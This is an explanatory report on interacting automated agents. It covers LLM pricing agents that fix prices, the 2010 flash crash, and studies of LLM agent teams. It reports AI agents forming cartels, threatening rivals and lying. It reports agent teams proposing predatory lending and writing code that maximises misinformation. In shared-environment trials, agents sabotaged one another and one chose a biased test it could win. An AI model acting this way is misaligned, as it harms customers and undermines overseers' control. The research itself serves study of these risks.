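A seller can now ask a general-purpose language model to set prices without first training it in the market. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) placed two agents running on GPT-4 in a market like the one Calvano and colleagues used, for 300 periods. Each agent received its own costs, sales and profits and both firms' prices for the last 100 periods, along with notes it had written to itself in the previous period. Its instructions were to maximise long-run profit, and did not mention collusion or reveal that the competitor was a computer. The agents could not exchange messages.

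Prices settled above the competitive level under both sets of instructions the researchers tried, in 21 runs of each. One set repeated the importance of profit, and the other added that pricing below the competitor usually sells more. A shop owner could choose either in good faith, but the first produced much higher prices, with profits close to a monopoly's. When asked, GPT-4 agents given the first set also answered that lower prices sell more, so the difference came from emphasis rather than new information.

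Fish and colleagues also tested whether what the agents wrote in their notes affected prices. Some of the notes were about wanting to avoid a price war. The researchers went back to early periods of finished runs, replaced an agent's notes with a sentence about avoiding price wars, and let it set a price again. This raised prices by about 5% of the monopoly markup, while sentences about undercutting lowered them by about the same amount. Each replacement also erased the agent's other notes, but that alone cannot explain effects in opposite directions.

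The evidence of punishment is weaker than for Q-learning. A competitor's price cut of 10 cents was associated with a cut by the agent in the next period of only about 1 cent under the instructions that led to the highest prices, and about 0.2 cents under the other instructions. This pattern is consistent with reward and punishment, as Fish and colleagues say, but such small responses would hardly deter a determined undercutter. The agents may have kept prices high largely because they wrongly expected undercutting to start a price war.

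Language models have also colluded in other markets. *Institutional AI* (2026) summarises experiments in which firms run by language models, each selling several goods, divided the market between them without communicating. It also describes work by Affonso (2026) on platforms and sellers that independently learn complementary ways to exploit the biases of customers' shopping agents. This collusion is between a platform and its sellers, and need not involve two competitors.

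When agents can exchange messages, some agree on prices. The forum post *emergent price fixing by llm auction agents* describes simulated auctions in which every model tested used a message channel to negotiate minimum prices among sellers. The best-known cases come from Vending-Bench Arena, an Andon Labs test in which several agents run competing vending machines at one location and can message and trade with each other. Futurism reported in February 2026 that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had formed a price-fixing cartel there.

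Its successor, Opus 4.8, still fixed prices, but less often than earlier models, according to Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026). In one run it considered whether another agent might report it for collusion, concluded that the simulation's rules allowed price coordination, and raised the prices of its main drinks by about 34%. It also threatened a price war against agents that departed from an agreed price. In the next test, Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench*, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 was the only one of three competing models to propose collusion. It also formed cartels in 9 of 12 runs of Andon Labs' other business simulations.

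Anderson (2026), in *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, reports that Anthropic attributed the cartels, along with lies and threats to rivals, to training on business tasks and to training meant to make Claude resistant to hostile agents. Anderson adds that the behaviour disappeared when Anthropic left this training out for Opus 4.8. However, Andon Labs found that price-fixing had become rarer but had not stopped.

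One company's training also cannot explain the behaviour of another company's model. Reece (2026) quotes a TechCrunch report on a July test in which OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol persuaded its competitors to charge at least $2.15 for drinks that cost $1.50, and then charged $2.14 itself. Customers in the Arena almost always choose the cheapest option, so undercutting by one cent can win most of the sales. Agreements between such agents may therefore be easy to reach but hard to keep. The agreements also leave a written record, unlike the conduct of the Q-learning programs.

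### Do the simulations apply to real markets?

Critics of this research object that the programs learn too slowly, that they are identical, and that the markets are too simple. All three are reasonable objections to the original experiment. At a mid-range setting, the Q-learning programs needed an average of 850,000 periods to learn, or about eight years if prices changed every five minutes.

Calvano and colleagues reply that profits begin to rise long before learning ends and that firms can train their software in simulation before using it. They tested the second point by pairing trained programs with new opponents. The profit gain fell from 85% to about 20%, then mostly recovered in less than a tenth of the original learning time. So a program that has practiced with one competitor learns to collude faster with the next, but it does not collude from the first day. Language models weaken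 the objection more, because they need no training period in the market. If the agents of Fish and colleagues changed prices every hour, their 300 periods would last less than two weeks.

Calvano and colleagues conceded that pricing programs of the same kind may coordinate more easily. Fish and colleagues later found high prices even when the pricing agents differed, and also when they used the newer model GPT-5.2. In practice, sellers who rent software from the same supplier do use near-identical algorithms.

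Calvano and colleagues met the complaint about simple markets by adding one complication at a time:

| Change to the simulated market | Profit gain |
|---|---|
| None (two equal firms) | 85% |
| Three firms | 64% |
| Four firms | 56% |
| One firm's cost is half the other's | 76% |
| Demand varies widely at random | 70% |
| A firm enters and leaves at random | below 60% |

Profits stayed well above the competitive level in every case. But a real market combines several of these complications, and the researchers did not test lasting changes in one firm's costs. Such changes matter because a competitor cannot easily tell whether a price cut reflects lower costs or an attempt to take its customers. The German study partly addresses this objection because it covers real stations and customers, but it cannot identify the mechanism. Together, the experiments and the field study show that harm without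 agreement between firms is a realistic possibility, but not how common it is.

### Assessing a market from outside

A competition authority can make little direct use of the profit-gain index, because no one observes the competitive and monopoly profits of a real market. Authorities can observe prices, and with legal powers they can obtain sales records and software. The German study is one model for this work because it compared markets before and after sellers adopted pricing algorithms, and markets with one adopter and with two. Fish and colleagues mention a young field that studies how to detect collusion from observed prices, including work by Hartline, Long and Zhang (2024).

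A *regret-based audit* uses a seller's own records to estimate its *regret*, which is the extra profit it would have made at the best alternative price if its competitors' prices had stayed the same. Suppose a shop buys kettles for €25 each and, like its competitor, sells them for €40. It sells 1,000 a week and makes €15,000. If it would have sold 1,300 at €38, it would have made €16,900, so its regret is at least €1,900 a week. At the competitive price, regret is zero because by definition neither shop could gain by changing its price alone, so high regret that persists for months is a warning sign.

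The shop may be passing up this money because undercutting would bring retaliation or because its algorithm is poor, and regret alone cannot distinguish the two. The auditor also needs to know how many kettles the shop would have sold at €38, which its records show only if it sometimes charged a similar price. Low regret does not guarantee competitive prices either. If one shop keeps its price high and the other always charges its most profitable price in response, the second shop has no regret but its customers still overpay, so an auditor needs both shops' records.

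Testing the software can help to distinguish a poor algorithm from one that punishes price cuts. Calvano and colleagues suggest that authorities demand the pricing algorithms and run them in a close simulation of the industry. The tester would force one price cut and record the prices that follow. The sign of punishment is a fall in the competitor's price steep enough to make the original cut unprofitable, followed by a return to the old high price. A fall alone would not be enough, because an ordinary competitor may also lower its price in response to a cheaper rival.

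Such a test has to include the algorithms that actually competed with each other, with everything they had learned. The experiment with new pairings shows that a regulator who tested one seller's trained program against a standard opponent might have measured a profit gain of 20% when the gain in the market was 85%.

Language models are also difficult to test because their output varies from run to run and a small change in the wording of their instructions can move prices. The tester therefore needs the exact model, instructions and notes, and must repeat the test many times. Andon Labs observed that Opus 4.8 was often aware of being in a simulation and sometimes used this to justify fixing prices. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* (2026) cautions that a simulated result does not prove that a model would behave the same way in a live business. Asking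 a model whether it would collude cannot replace testing it. When Fish and colleagues asked ChatGPT whether it would lead a seller into collusion, it answered that it would not.

Officials increasingly expect companies to understand their own pricing software. Fish and colleagues quote Daniel Glad of the US Department of Justice, who said in 2026 that "'The model did it' is not compliance." The department's case against RealPage, whose software recommends rents to landlords, illustrates what a remedy can require. Under a settlement proposed in November 2025, RealPage would stop using competing landlords' non-public data when recommending rents, train its models on such data only once it is at least a year old, and accept a court-appointed monitor. These terms would cut the link between competing landlords that runs through their shared software supplier. They would not have affected the Q-learning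 programs, which used only their own profits and prices that any customer could see.

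## The 2010 flash crash and automated trading since

The Q-learning sellers affected one another only through public prices. Trading programs on an exchange interact in the same way, but they react far faster, and a sale by one can lower the price the others act on. On 6 May 2010, the Dow Jones index of US shares lost about 1,000 points in four and a half minutes and regained nearly all of them in the next fifteen. Aldrich, Grundfest and Laughlin (2016) point out in *The Flash Crash* that no news about the economy or the companies explained the fall.

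The main official account is *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010). It is a joint report by the staffs of the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which oversees US futures markets, and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which oversees share trading.

### The afternoon of 6 May

The crash began in the E-mini, a futures contract whose value follows the S&P 500 index of large US companies. Prices had been falling all day, and buyers were becoming scarce. At 2:32 p.m. Eastern time, a mutual fund company, later identified as Waddell & Reed, began to sell 75,000 contracts worth $4.1 billion to protect against a fall in the shares it held. Its program was set to sell 9% of the number of contracts that the whole market had traded in the previous minute, regardless of the price or how long the sale would take.

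Tying sales to volume normally restrains a large seller, who sells more only when others are trading more. But volume also rises when the same contracts change hands repeatedly. If the market trades 50,000 contracts in one minute, the program sells about 4,500 in the next. If fast traders then resell contracts to one another until volume reaches 100,000, the program sells about 9,000, even though no additional investor wants to buy. The joint report calls this a "hot-potato" effect, and *High Frequency Trading and the Flash Crash* (Kyle, 2014) connects it to the speed of the fund's selling. An economist's blog post, *Positive Feedback and the Flash Crash* (2010), calls it positive feedback, a loop that strengthens whatever started it.

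Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues (2017), in another paper called *The Flash Crash*, examined every E-mini trade that day and on the three days before. They identified 16 accounts as high-frequency traders, which buy and sell constantly while holding few contracts. These accounts made up 29% of the day's volume. According to the joint report, high-frequency traders bought and sold over 27,000 contracts in the 14 seconds before 2:45:27, but their combined holdings grew by only about 200. Trading volume was high even though almost no one was buying contracts to hold.

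By 2:45:28, buy orders for fewer than 1,050 contracts remained, less than 1% of the number at the start of the day. The fund's program had sold about 35,000 contracts. At 2:40 the E-mini was 4.4% below the previous day's close, and at its lowest point it was 9.2% below, according to initial figures from the SEC (2010).

At that moment, an automatic safeguard at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange stopped E-mini trading for five seconds. The safeguard acts when a chain of automatic orders would move the price by more than six index points. During the pause, traders could still enter, change or cancel orders, and an auction then set a new starting price. When trading resumed, the price steadied and began to rise.

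By then the fall had spread to shares. Some traders had been buying E-minis, which were cheap, and selling the corresponding shares or funds that track the index. This is ordinary *arbitrage*, which keeps prices in different markets aligned, and here it spread the selling from the futures market to the stock market. The worst share prices came after the futures had started to recover. Accenture's shares fell from $39.98 at 2:46 to one cent at 2:49, and were back at $39.51 by 2:50. Many small investors had placed stop-loss orders, which sell automatically once a price falls to a set level, and there were few buyers when these orders were triggered. Between 2:40 and 3:00, more than 20,000 trades in over 300 securities took place at prices at least 60% away from those of 2:40. By 3:08, most prices were back to normal.

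The fund's program and most other trading programs of the time followed fixed rules, so the case shows the effects that interaction can have without learning. Aldrich and colleagues note that outside analysts have no access to the specifications of most of the other programs.

### Disputes over the cause

Waddell & Reed denied that it had disrupted the market. In a statement reported in FOW's *Regulators focus on S&P 500 futures in 'flash crash' probe*, it said that the market normally absorbs trades of this size easily and that the E-mini had risen during its sale. The rise is weak evidence, because more than half of the 75,000 contracts were still unsold when trading paused, so the sale probably continued into the recovery. But the claim about size has some merit, because the same order might have done much less damage on a calmer day.

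Kirilenko and colleagues tested whether high-frequency traders, whom many people blamed for the crash, had behaved unusually. They compared second-by-second changes in these traders' holdings with changes in price, and found the same relationship during the crash as on the three previous days. The high-frequency traders never held more than about 4,000 contracts between them, and slower intermediaries held at most 1,500. Those limits protected the firms from losses but left no one to take on most of the fund's 75,000 contracts.

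Shortly before the pause, however, high-frequency traders rapidly sold about 2,000 contracts they had bought earlier, and the price fell considerably further. In a 2014 draft, Kirilenko and colleagues concluded that these traders had not caused the crash but had contributed to it by insisting on trading immediately, ahead of slower participants. A supervisor looking for a malfunctioning program would have found nothing wrong with them, since they were trading as they did every day.

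A third paper, Menkveld and Yueshen's *The Flash Crash*, emphasises the links between markets. It presents what they call suggestive evidence that arbitrage broke down, leaving the seller dependent on the buyers in a single market. An INSEAD Knowledge article about the research adds that the shares whose prices first diverged between exchanges were also the first to crash. Arbitrage may therefore have spread the selling early on, and its breakdown may have made the crash worse.

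In 2015, US authorities also blamed Navinder Singh Sarao, a trader who worked in London. He had practised *spoofing*, placing orders that one intends to cancel in order to mislead others about supply or demand. According to the CFTC's *Federal Court in Chicago Orders U.K. Resident Navinder Singh Sarao to Pay* (2016), he used a program that kept four to six very large sell orders a few price steps above the best offer and moved them whenever the market moved, so that hardly anyone could accept them. On the day of the crash, these orders made up 20 to 29% of all sell orders in the E-mini.

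Sarao pleaded guilty to one count of spoofing and one of wire fraud, and a court ordered him to pay more than $38 million in a separate civil case. He was later sentenced to a year of home detention, as the Los Angeles Times reported in *Trader blamed for 2010 'flash crash' gets no jail for spoofing* (2020). He admitted contributing to an extreme imbalance between sell and buy orders, but did not admit causing the crash.

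Aldrich and colleagues used the full record of orders, down to the millisecond, to test whether such an imbalance moves prices. They found almost no relationship between orders placed that far from the current price and later price movements. They consider it "highly unlikely" that Sarao caused the crash and find the joint report's explanation consistent with the data, but they cannot rule out that some programs monitored distant orders and withdrew because of them. Sarao's program cancelled its orders at 2:40, just before the steepest fall, but the orders could still have contributed if they had already driven some buyers away. He admitted manipulating the market on at least eleven other days, so spoofing alone was evidently not enough to produce a crash of this kind.

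### The arithmetic of amplification

Suppose an investor has to sell $100 million of shares, and the resulting fall in price forces others to sell $50 million. Those sales force a further $25 million, and so on, until the total approaches $200 million. If each unit of forced selling triggers $g$ further units, the total for every unit of the original shock is

$$1 + g + g^2 + g^3 + \dots = \frac{1}{1-g} \qquad (0 \le g < 1).$$

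At $g = 0.5$ the total is twice the shock, and at $g = 0.9$ it is ten times the shock. At $g = 1$ every round is as large as the one before, so the total grows without limit, and above 1 each round is larger than the last. Small errors in $g$ matter most near 1. Raising $g$ from 0.5 to 0.55 increases the total by about a tenth, while raising it from 0.9 to 0.95 doubles it.

The value of $g$ depends on the whole market. If ten firms each respond to a dollar of forced selling by selling another nine cents' worth, $g$ is 0.9. A supervisor who tested one of these firms alone would calculate total selling of 1.1 times the shock and see no cause for concern.

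The formula assumes that $g$ stays constant, but a falling price can set off more stop-loss orders, which raises $g$, or attract bargain hunters, which lowers it. It also leaves out time, which matters because buyers have a chance to arrive if ten rounds of selling take a month but not if they take a minute. It omits the limits on real selling too, such as exchange pauses or firms running out of shares to sell. The formula explains why similar reactions are dangerous but cannot predict the size of a crash.

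Aldrich and colleagues built a simulation that allows for some of this, because slower investors who trade on their view of a share's value can leave the market. In their model, the likelihood of a flash crash depends on the ratio of these investors to fast traders who use up the available orders.

### What learning could change

The Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee, which monitors risks to the UK financial system, published its main assessment of AI in April 2025. Regulation Tomorrow's *Financial Stability in Focus* (2025) lists the topics as banks' and insurers' core decisions, financial markets, dependence on AI suppliers, and cyberattacks. The Bank of England's *Financial Stability in Focus* (2025) warns that firms using similar models or data may take similar positions and then sell at the same time, which would be a correlated failure. If only five of the ten firms in the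 earlier example reacted to a given fall, $g$ would be 0.45 and the total 1.8 times the shock. If all ten rented the same model and reacted together, the total would be ten times the shock. Estimates that treat the firms as independent would miss this common cause.

The Bank also considers programs that learn to exploit weaknesses in other firms' trading strategies, or learn that market stress is profitable and act to cause it. Sarao designed his spoofing program to mislead other traders. A program trained only to make money might discover a similar tactic without anyone intending it, and its developers might notice only the good returns.

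Bank of England officials have made similar statements more recently. Deputy Governor Sarah Breeden warned in June 2026 that trading agents could amplify volatility if they reacted in unison, according to *Bank of England's Breeden warns AI agents could trigger market meltdowns* (Constantin, 2026). In November, committee member Jonathan Hall added that such agents might collude and threaten the supply of willing buyers and sellers, according to *Bank of England warns AI trading agents could amplify market stress* (Jakubowski, 2026). The committee's assessment that month also examined agents at different institutions responding to similar information, according to *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI* (Business Quarter, 2026).

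These warnings describe what could happen, and the observed facts are more modest. Treasury Today (2025) cites an official survey from 2024 in which three quarters of UK financial firms used AI. That figure covers every use of AI, so it does not show how many firms let a learned component trade. The Bank has also observed investors holding similar positions, and in July 2026 it said that these, together with borrowing, could worsen a fall in share prices, according to Cyprus Mail's *BoE warns of financial risks from AI-related tech bets* (2026). But that warning concerned investors betting on AI companies, and the danger would exist even if people made every trade. The evidence that trading programs might learn to collude is weaker still, because the experiments with Q-learning and GPT-4 simulated shops, not exchanges.

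Learning could also make markets more stable. A program that had learned from past flash crashes that prices often recover within minutes might buy during the next one, which would lower $g$. But an assessor can't easily predict how a learned program will react to an unprecedented fall, and retraining can change its reaction. A person may not be able to step in either. Breeden said at the end of June 2026 that relying on human oversight of everything an agent does was probably unrealistic. The 2010 crash supports her view, because its steepest part lasted less than five minutes.

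### How finance assesses interacting firms

Trading firms test their programs before using them. EU rules have required this since 2018, including checks that a program keeps working in stressed markets. A common test replays recorded prices and orders to see what the program would have done, but the recorded market does not respond to the program's orders. If Waddell & Reed had replayed an ordinary day, its program would have sold 9% of the recorded volume, which its own sales could not increase. The test would not have reproduced the feedback loop that sped up the selling, so the program would probably have passed.

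Exchanges therefore also use *circuit breakers*, automatic pauses such as the one that stopped E-mini trading. Exchanges can pause trading without knowing how any program works, which is useful when the programs learn. In 2010, prices recovered almost immediately after the pause, and the joint report treats it as the turning point. Aldrich and colleagues are less certain, because they found that reports of trades in a large index fund were increasingly delayed during the crash. Once the delay reached 90 seconds, the reporting system began to label the trades as late, and the recovery started immediately afterwards. Traders may have returned because they could trust the data again. This finding is preliminary, and the pause may still have been necessary.

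Accenture's shares fell to one cent three minutes later, which shows that a pause in one market does not protect the others. US regulators have since added pauses for individual shares, but flash crashes have continued. INSEAD Knowledge lists cases in 2013, when a hacked Associated Press account falsely reported explosions at the White House, and in 2019.

The Bank of England is also exploring "kill switches" for trading, according to Computer Weekly's *Bank of England explores trading 'kill switches' to contain AI meltdowns* (2026). Turning off a faulty seller could break the loop. But turning off many programs at once would remove buyers too, and a lack of buyers was part of the problem in 2010.

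A *system-wide stress exercise* lets a supervisor study how firms would interact in a crisis before one happens. An ordinary stress test checks whether one bank would survive a given scenario. In a system-wide exercise, the supervisor gives many firms the same scenario and asks each what it would buy, sell or borrow. The supervisor adds up the answers, works out their effect on prices and the availability of loans, and sends the firms the new conditions for another round.

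Suppose bond prices fall 5% and the firms report that they would sell £10 billion of bonds. The supervisor estimates that these sales would push prices down another 2%, and the firms sell a further £6 billion in the next round. That suggests $g$ is about 0.6, so total sales could reach £25 billion if the pattern continued, an estimate no firm could have made from its own records.

The Bank ran its first exercise of this kind in 2023 and 2024 with about 50 firms, including banks, insurers, pension funds and hedge funds. It found that some funds expected to borrow from banks that did not plan to lend them more in a crisis. Each firm's plan could look sensible by itself, and the conflict appeared only when the Bank compared the plans.

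PYMNTS's *Bank of England Probes AI Threats to UK Financial Stability* reports that the Bank of England will use its AI scenarios to inform its wider stress testing, including system-wide exercises. Tests on trading agents will focus on "herding", in which many agents make the same move at once, according to Insurance Journal's *Bank of England Says it Is Testing AI Risks to Financial System* (2026). The Bank gave these details in a letter rejecting a parliamentary committee's charge that it was taking a "wait-and-see" approach to AI.

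The existing method needs to change for trained trading models, because staff can say what they would do in a scenario but may not know what their model would do. The firms would have to run the actual programs, preferably in one simulated market where the programs could react to each other, and repeat the exercise after major retraining.

Such an exercise also requires a supervisor with access to every important firm, because competitors will not show one another their positions or trading software. A supervisor's access is usually limited to one country, and sometimes to only some of the markets within it. In 2010, the fund sold futures, which the CFTC oversees, while the one-cent trades were in shares, which the SEC oversees. The two agencies published their joint reconstruction nearly five months after the crash.

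## Language-model agents working in groups

Language-model agents can affect one another in more ways than trading programs on an exchange, which interact through orders and prices. They can send each other instructions, arguments and false statements, and they can edit the same files. Developers test the models behind these agents at length, but mostly one agent at a time. According to Anderson, the *system cards* in which companies publish their test results contain almost no tests of groups, apart from Vending-Bench Arena and some basic tests in the card for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5. Researchers outside product testing have begun to compare groups of agents with single agents that run on the same model.

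### Agents that divide one job

*Why do multi-agent LLM systems fail?* (Cemri, Pan and colleagues, 2025) classifies the ways teams of agents go wrong. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) reports that this classification has 14 failure modes and a Cohen's kappa of 0.88. Cohen's kappa measures how often people who label the same records agree, after allowing for chance, and 1 means perfect agreement. The modes fall under specification, coordination and verification. At the invented retailer, a refund agent might have unclear instructions about damaged goods, never hear from another agent that the customer has already received a refund, or send its decision out unchecked. A list of failure modes can't show whether a single agent would have done better.

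Kim and colleagues compared a single agent with four kinds of team on six sets of tasks, using nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. In an *independent* team, the agents work separately and a final step joins their answers without comparing them. In a *centralised* team, one agent, the orchestrator, hands out the work and checks what comes back. The other two kinds let agents debate, with or without an orchestrator. Every arrangement had the same tools and total computing budget, so an agent in a team could take fewer steps than an agent working alone.

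The results depended heavily on the task. In financial analysis, single agents succeeded 34.9% of the time and centralised teams 63.1%, because several agents could search different sources at once. In a planning test based on the game Minecraft, a single agent succeeded 56.8% of the time and every kind of team did worse, with independent teams succeeding only 17% of the time. To build a stone wall, a single agent looks up the recipe, moves the stone into place and crafts the wall. In a centralised team, one agent was assigned the recipe, a second checked an inventory that all the agents could already see, and only the third did necessary work.

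Kim and colleagues also measured how errors grow, and their best-known figures are easy to misread. They report that errors grow 17.2 times in independent teams and 4.4 times in centralised ones. This does not mean that independent teams give 17 times as many wrong answers. The figures estimate, from the text the agents produced, how much extra work failures of coordination caused. A plainer measure divides the team's failure rate by the single agent's:

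$$A = \frac{E_{\text{team}}}{E_{\text{single}}}$$

By this measure, errors typically grow by a factor of only 1.1 to 1.3, but the factor varies widely between tasks. In the planning test, independent teams failed 83% of the time and single agents 43.2%, so $A$ is 1.9. In financial analysis, centralised teams failed 36.9% of the time and single agents 65.1%, so $A$ is about 0.57, which means that working as a team reduced errors.

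Teams that check their work did better on both measures, but the independent teams had little chance to do well because nothing in their design compared one answer with another. A majority vote might have removed some of their errors. Kim and colleagues fitted a statistical model that identified the best arrangement for 87% of the cases they had held back, but it explained only 37% of the variation in performance. A company could use the model to choose a design, but not to predict how often that design will fail.

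In some teams, agents work in a chain, and each builds on the previous agent's output. *From Spark to Fire* (2026) describes an experiment that planted an error in the first agent's instructions. In chains built with the frameworks LangChain and MetaGPT, the share of agents that had adopted the error rose in steps as the work moved along. Repetition strengthens this kind of cascade when an agent receives work from several others. In the paper's model, if a false claim from one agent has a 30% chance of convincing another, receiving it from three agents raises the chance to $1 - 0.7^3$, or about 66%, even if all three got the claim from the same source.

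### Teams that do the job by worse means

A team of agents can also do harm while succeeding at its task. *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents* (Shen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared single agents with teams running on the same model, using 12 tasks that each set a business goal against other people's interests. The researchers, several of whom work at Anthropic, tested Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1, Opus 4.5 and Sonnet 4, and OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and GPT-5-mini.

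In ten of the tasks, the agents formed a consultancy that wrote a proposal for a client. Shen and colleagues based each task on conduct that a US federal agency had penalised. In one, a bank wanted to earn more from consumer loans and mentioned that its most profitable customers were often poorer households and members of minorities who kept extending their loans. A single agent running Opus 4.1 refused to target these customers and proposed clearer fees and financial education instead. A team of agents running the same model proposed looking for customers in areas with household incomes below $45,000, selling them loans designed to be refinanced every 18 months, and preparing documents to defend the practice to regulators.

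Language models graded each proposal from 1 to 7, separately for business value and ethics. The ethics rubric follows the published constitution that Anthropic uses to train Claude, so a low score means a proposal falls short of Anthropic's own standard. In the loan task, the single agent's refusal scored 2 for business value and 7 for ethics, while the team's proposal scored 5.5 and 2.5. Across all ten consulting tasks, single agents on Opus 4.1 scored 2.92 points higher for ethics than teams.

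Some of this gap comes from refusals, which get very high ethics scores and were more common among single agents. Among proposals that did what the client asked, the gap is still 2.27 points, more than three quarters of its full size. The grading models might also have rewarded cautious wording. As a check, people rated 74 proposals by what would happen if a company carried them out, without knowing which came from teams. On a scale from 0 to 1, they gave the single agents' proposals an average of 0.72 and the teams' 0.38, compared with 0.85 and 0.42 from the grading models. The human ratings support the finding, though the difference is somewhat smaller. Only one person rated each proposal, so agreement between raters can't be measured.

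The business scores are more questionable. One rubric item is whether the proposal solves the client's problem instead of pivoting to an easier or more ethical one, so an agent that declines the harmful part of a request loses business points by design.

The two software tasks avoid this problem, because the researchers could run the finished programs and measure what they did. In one, agents built a program to select 50 news articles, using data in which false stories attracted more views. In the other, their program decided which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, when treating a patient cost eight times as much as discharging one. On average, the news programs written by Opus 4.1 teams attracted more views than those written by single agents, and the teams' sepsis programs had lower costs per patient. The teams' programs also selected more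 false stories and missed more cases of sepsis.

One run of the news task went especially badly. The single agent's program ranked articles lower if they were likely to be false, and 20% of its selection was misinformation. In the team, one agent wrote documentation that listed reducing misinformation as a goal, but another wrote code that ranked articles higher if they were likely to be false, and 88% of the selection was misinformation. The team's program drew 4.1 million views, compared with 2.7 million for the single agent's. Readers would have seen the same articles whatever the cause, but a misunderstanding may be a better explanation than a decision to sacrifice accuracy for views, because the ranking code would have made sense in a tool that flags suspicious articles for review.

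Shen and colleagues propose two causes. First, when a manager divides the work, agents with narrow assignments, such as financial projections, overlook constraints that nobody wrote into their part. Second, agents that object are easy to bypass. In the consultancies, other agents stopped emailing colleagues who had refused or raised concerns, so the objections often did not reach the agent writing the proposal. Both explanations are plausible, but they rest on reading the transcripts. Giving every agent the client's full request would test the first one more directly.

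The software teams already used an obvious remedy, which is to have agents review one another's work. Each piece of a programmer's work needed a colleague's approval, but reviewers tended to run the existing tests and approve. In one run, an agent that had written a fairly balanced ranking method approved a colleague's plan to maximise misinformation. Shen and colleagues state that simple review-based remedies did not close the gap, but they report no results for these remedies and leave the subject to future work. They also generated 90 consultancies of 3 to 16 agents, some flat and some hierarchical, and found that the organisation's shape had only small effects. Ethics scores depended more on how many agents had instructions to ignore ethics.

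Changing the model had a much larger effect. On a scale from 0 to 1, the ethics penalty for working as a team fell from 0.483 with Opus 4.1 to 0.045 with Opus 4.5 in the consulting tasks, and from 0.154 to 0.007 in the sepsis task. In the news task it stayed at 0.142, because Opus 4.5 reduced its misinformation recommendations by the same amount alone and in a team. A better-behaved model can therefore produce a better-behaved team, but an assessor could not have known in advance in which tasks the penalty would shrink. In a blog post on the work, Shen and colleagues conclude that safety results for single agents "do not certify multi-agent deployments."

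Sonnet 4's gaps were about as large as Opus 4.1's, but the OpenAI models did not follow the pattern. GPT-4.1 scored low for ethics both alone and in a team. GPT-5-mini was often more effective alone because its agents failed to send emails in the right format. Claude's constitution is an odd standard for another company's models, so the researchers also graded these models against OpenAI's own published specification. Single agents then scored higher than teams in a few tasks, including the loan task, and about the same in the rest.

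An earlier version of the paper was called *AI Organizations Are More Effective but Less Aligned than Individual Agents*. Shen and colleagues later changed "are" to "can be" to fit these mixed results. The weaker wording is right because they designed every task so that the business goal conflicted with ethics, and in the software tasks no program could fully satisfy both. Their experiments establish that the gap exists for some models in realistic settings, but not how often it would appear in ordinary work. All five models date from 2025, and newer models may not have the same gap, given the improvement between Opus 4.1 and Opus 4.5, which Anthropic released a few months apart.

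### Agents that share an environment

Unlike the agents in these teams, which worked for the same client, agents that serve different people may meet only because they use the same machine. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes an experiment of this kind, inspired by behaviour the company had seen in real use. Three agents running on the same model each had their own virtual machine, which is a computer simulated in software, and access to a fourth machine that ran a Python program. Each agent had instructions to rewrite this program in a different language, a job that any one of them could have done alone without causing harm. At first, none of the agents knew about the others.

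Anthropic tested groups of agents in 120 four-hour trials per model. With every model, the agents soon assumed that someone was obstructing them on purpose and began to sabotage one another. They disabled one another's accounts, repeatedly shut down one another's programs and disguised their own code. With the older models Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, most trials either ended with one agent locking the others out or never settled. With Mythos 5, 98% ended in a truce. In many of the truces across the models, the agents apologised, removed their hostile code and asked for a person to decide.

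The 98% figure describes only how the trials ended. In some of them, an agent running on Mythos 5 locked the others out and restored their access later, by which time a real company might have lost hours of service. In several trials, the agents agreed to a contest over which version of the program performed best, and the losers gave up. The agent writing in Rust looked for a test that would seem neutral but that it would probably win. A contest is better than sabotage, but the agents still settled a question that the people who gave them conflicting instructions should have decided.

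Agents can also interfere with one another because they behave alike. In another experiment, Anthropic had agents submit jobs to a system with limited capacity. Checking often for a free place is sensible for one agent, but all of them did it, up to 30 times a second. In one trial they made 2.4 million requests and the system accepted 117 jobs. In a separate project, 18 of 30 agents that started at the same time chose the same name for their code branch. Anthropic expects agents in real use to vary more, since they will have different histories and will not all run on Claude.

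Some groups make poor use of what their members know. Anthropic gave groups of four agents a choice between two options, such as two candidates for a job. The facts shared by all four agents favoured the wrong option, and each deciding fact was known to only one agent. A single agent given all the facts chose correctly almost every time. After discussion, groups running on most models chose correctly in only 17 to 36% of 400 trials, worse than chance. Groups running on Mythos 5 reached about 85%.

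The success of Mythos 5 complicates a claim by Bajaj and colleagues, whose experiments on credit applications appeared earlier. They report that larger models in a group reached almost total agreement and corrected few errors, while smaller ones stayed more independent. They attribute this to capable models writing more persuasive reasons, which makes the other models more likely to defer. That may be true of the 2024 models they tested, but it cannot hold in general if one of the most capable models of 2026 does best at bringing out facts that the other models in its group lack.

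No simple instruction would fix such groups. Telling agents to give more weight to a lone dissenter would help the group choosing between candidates, but it would also give a lone liar more influence. In a related test, an agent chose routes using reports from four scouts, one of which sometimes lied. Nobody warned the agent that any report might be false. Mythos 5 chose correctly about 85% of the time even when the scout lied often, while the Sonnet models' accuracy fell to 62%.

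Coordination can have benefits too, though much of the apparent advantage in Anthropic's main comparison may have come from letting agents choose where to search. Forty-five agents running on Mythos Preview shared a forum and searched 15 open-source projects for security flaws. They found 266 flaws while generating 27 million tokens (the short pieces of text that language models work with), or about 10 flaws per million tokens. Agents working independently found 21 while generating 6.5 million tokens, or about 3 per million. But the independent agents were told to search only the core of each project, and about half of the flaws the coordinated agents found were elsewhere. Within the core, the two methods found flaws at roughly the same rate for the same effort. The coordinated agents also missed 9 of the 21 flaws that the independent agents found, so a company looking for flaws would have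 reason to use both methods.

Anthropic had groups of up to 80 agents build a computer game together. Unlike the agents searching for flaws, these agents depended on one another's work. Agents on Opus 4.6 submitted 980 changes to the shared code, but few made it into the game, often because they conflicted. Agents on Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview got most of their changes accepted, but largely because each agent kept to its own files. Of the models tested, only Sonnet 5 combined a high acceptance rate with real sharing of code. An assessor who looked only at the share of accepted changes would therefore have overestimated how much the Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview agents cooperated.

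### The July 2026 incident

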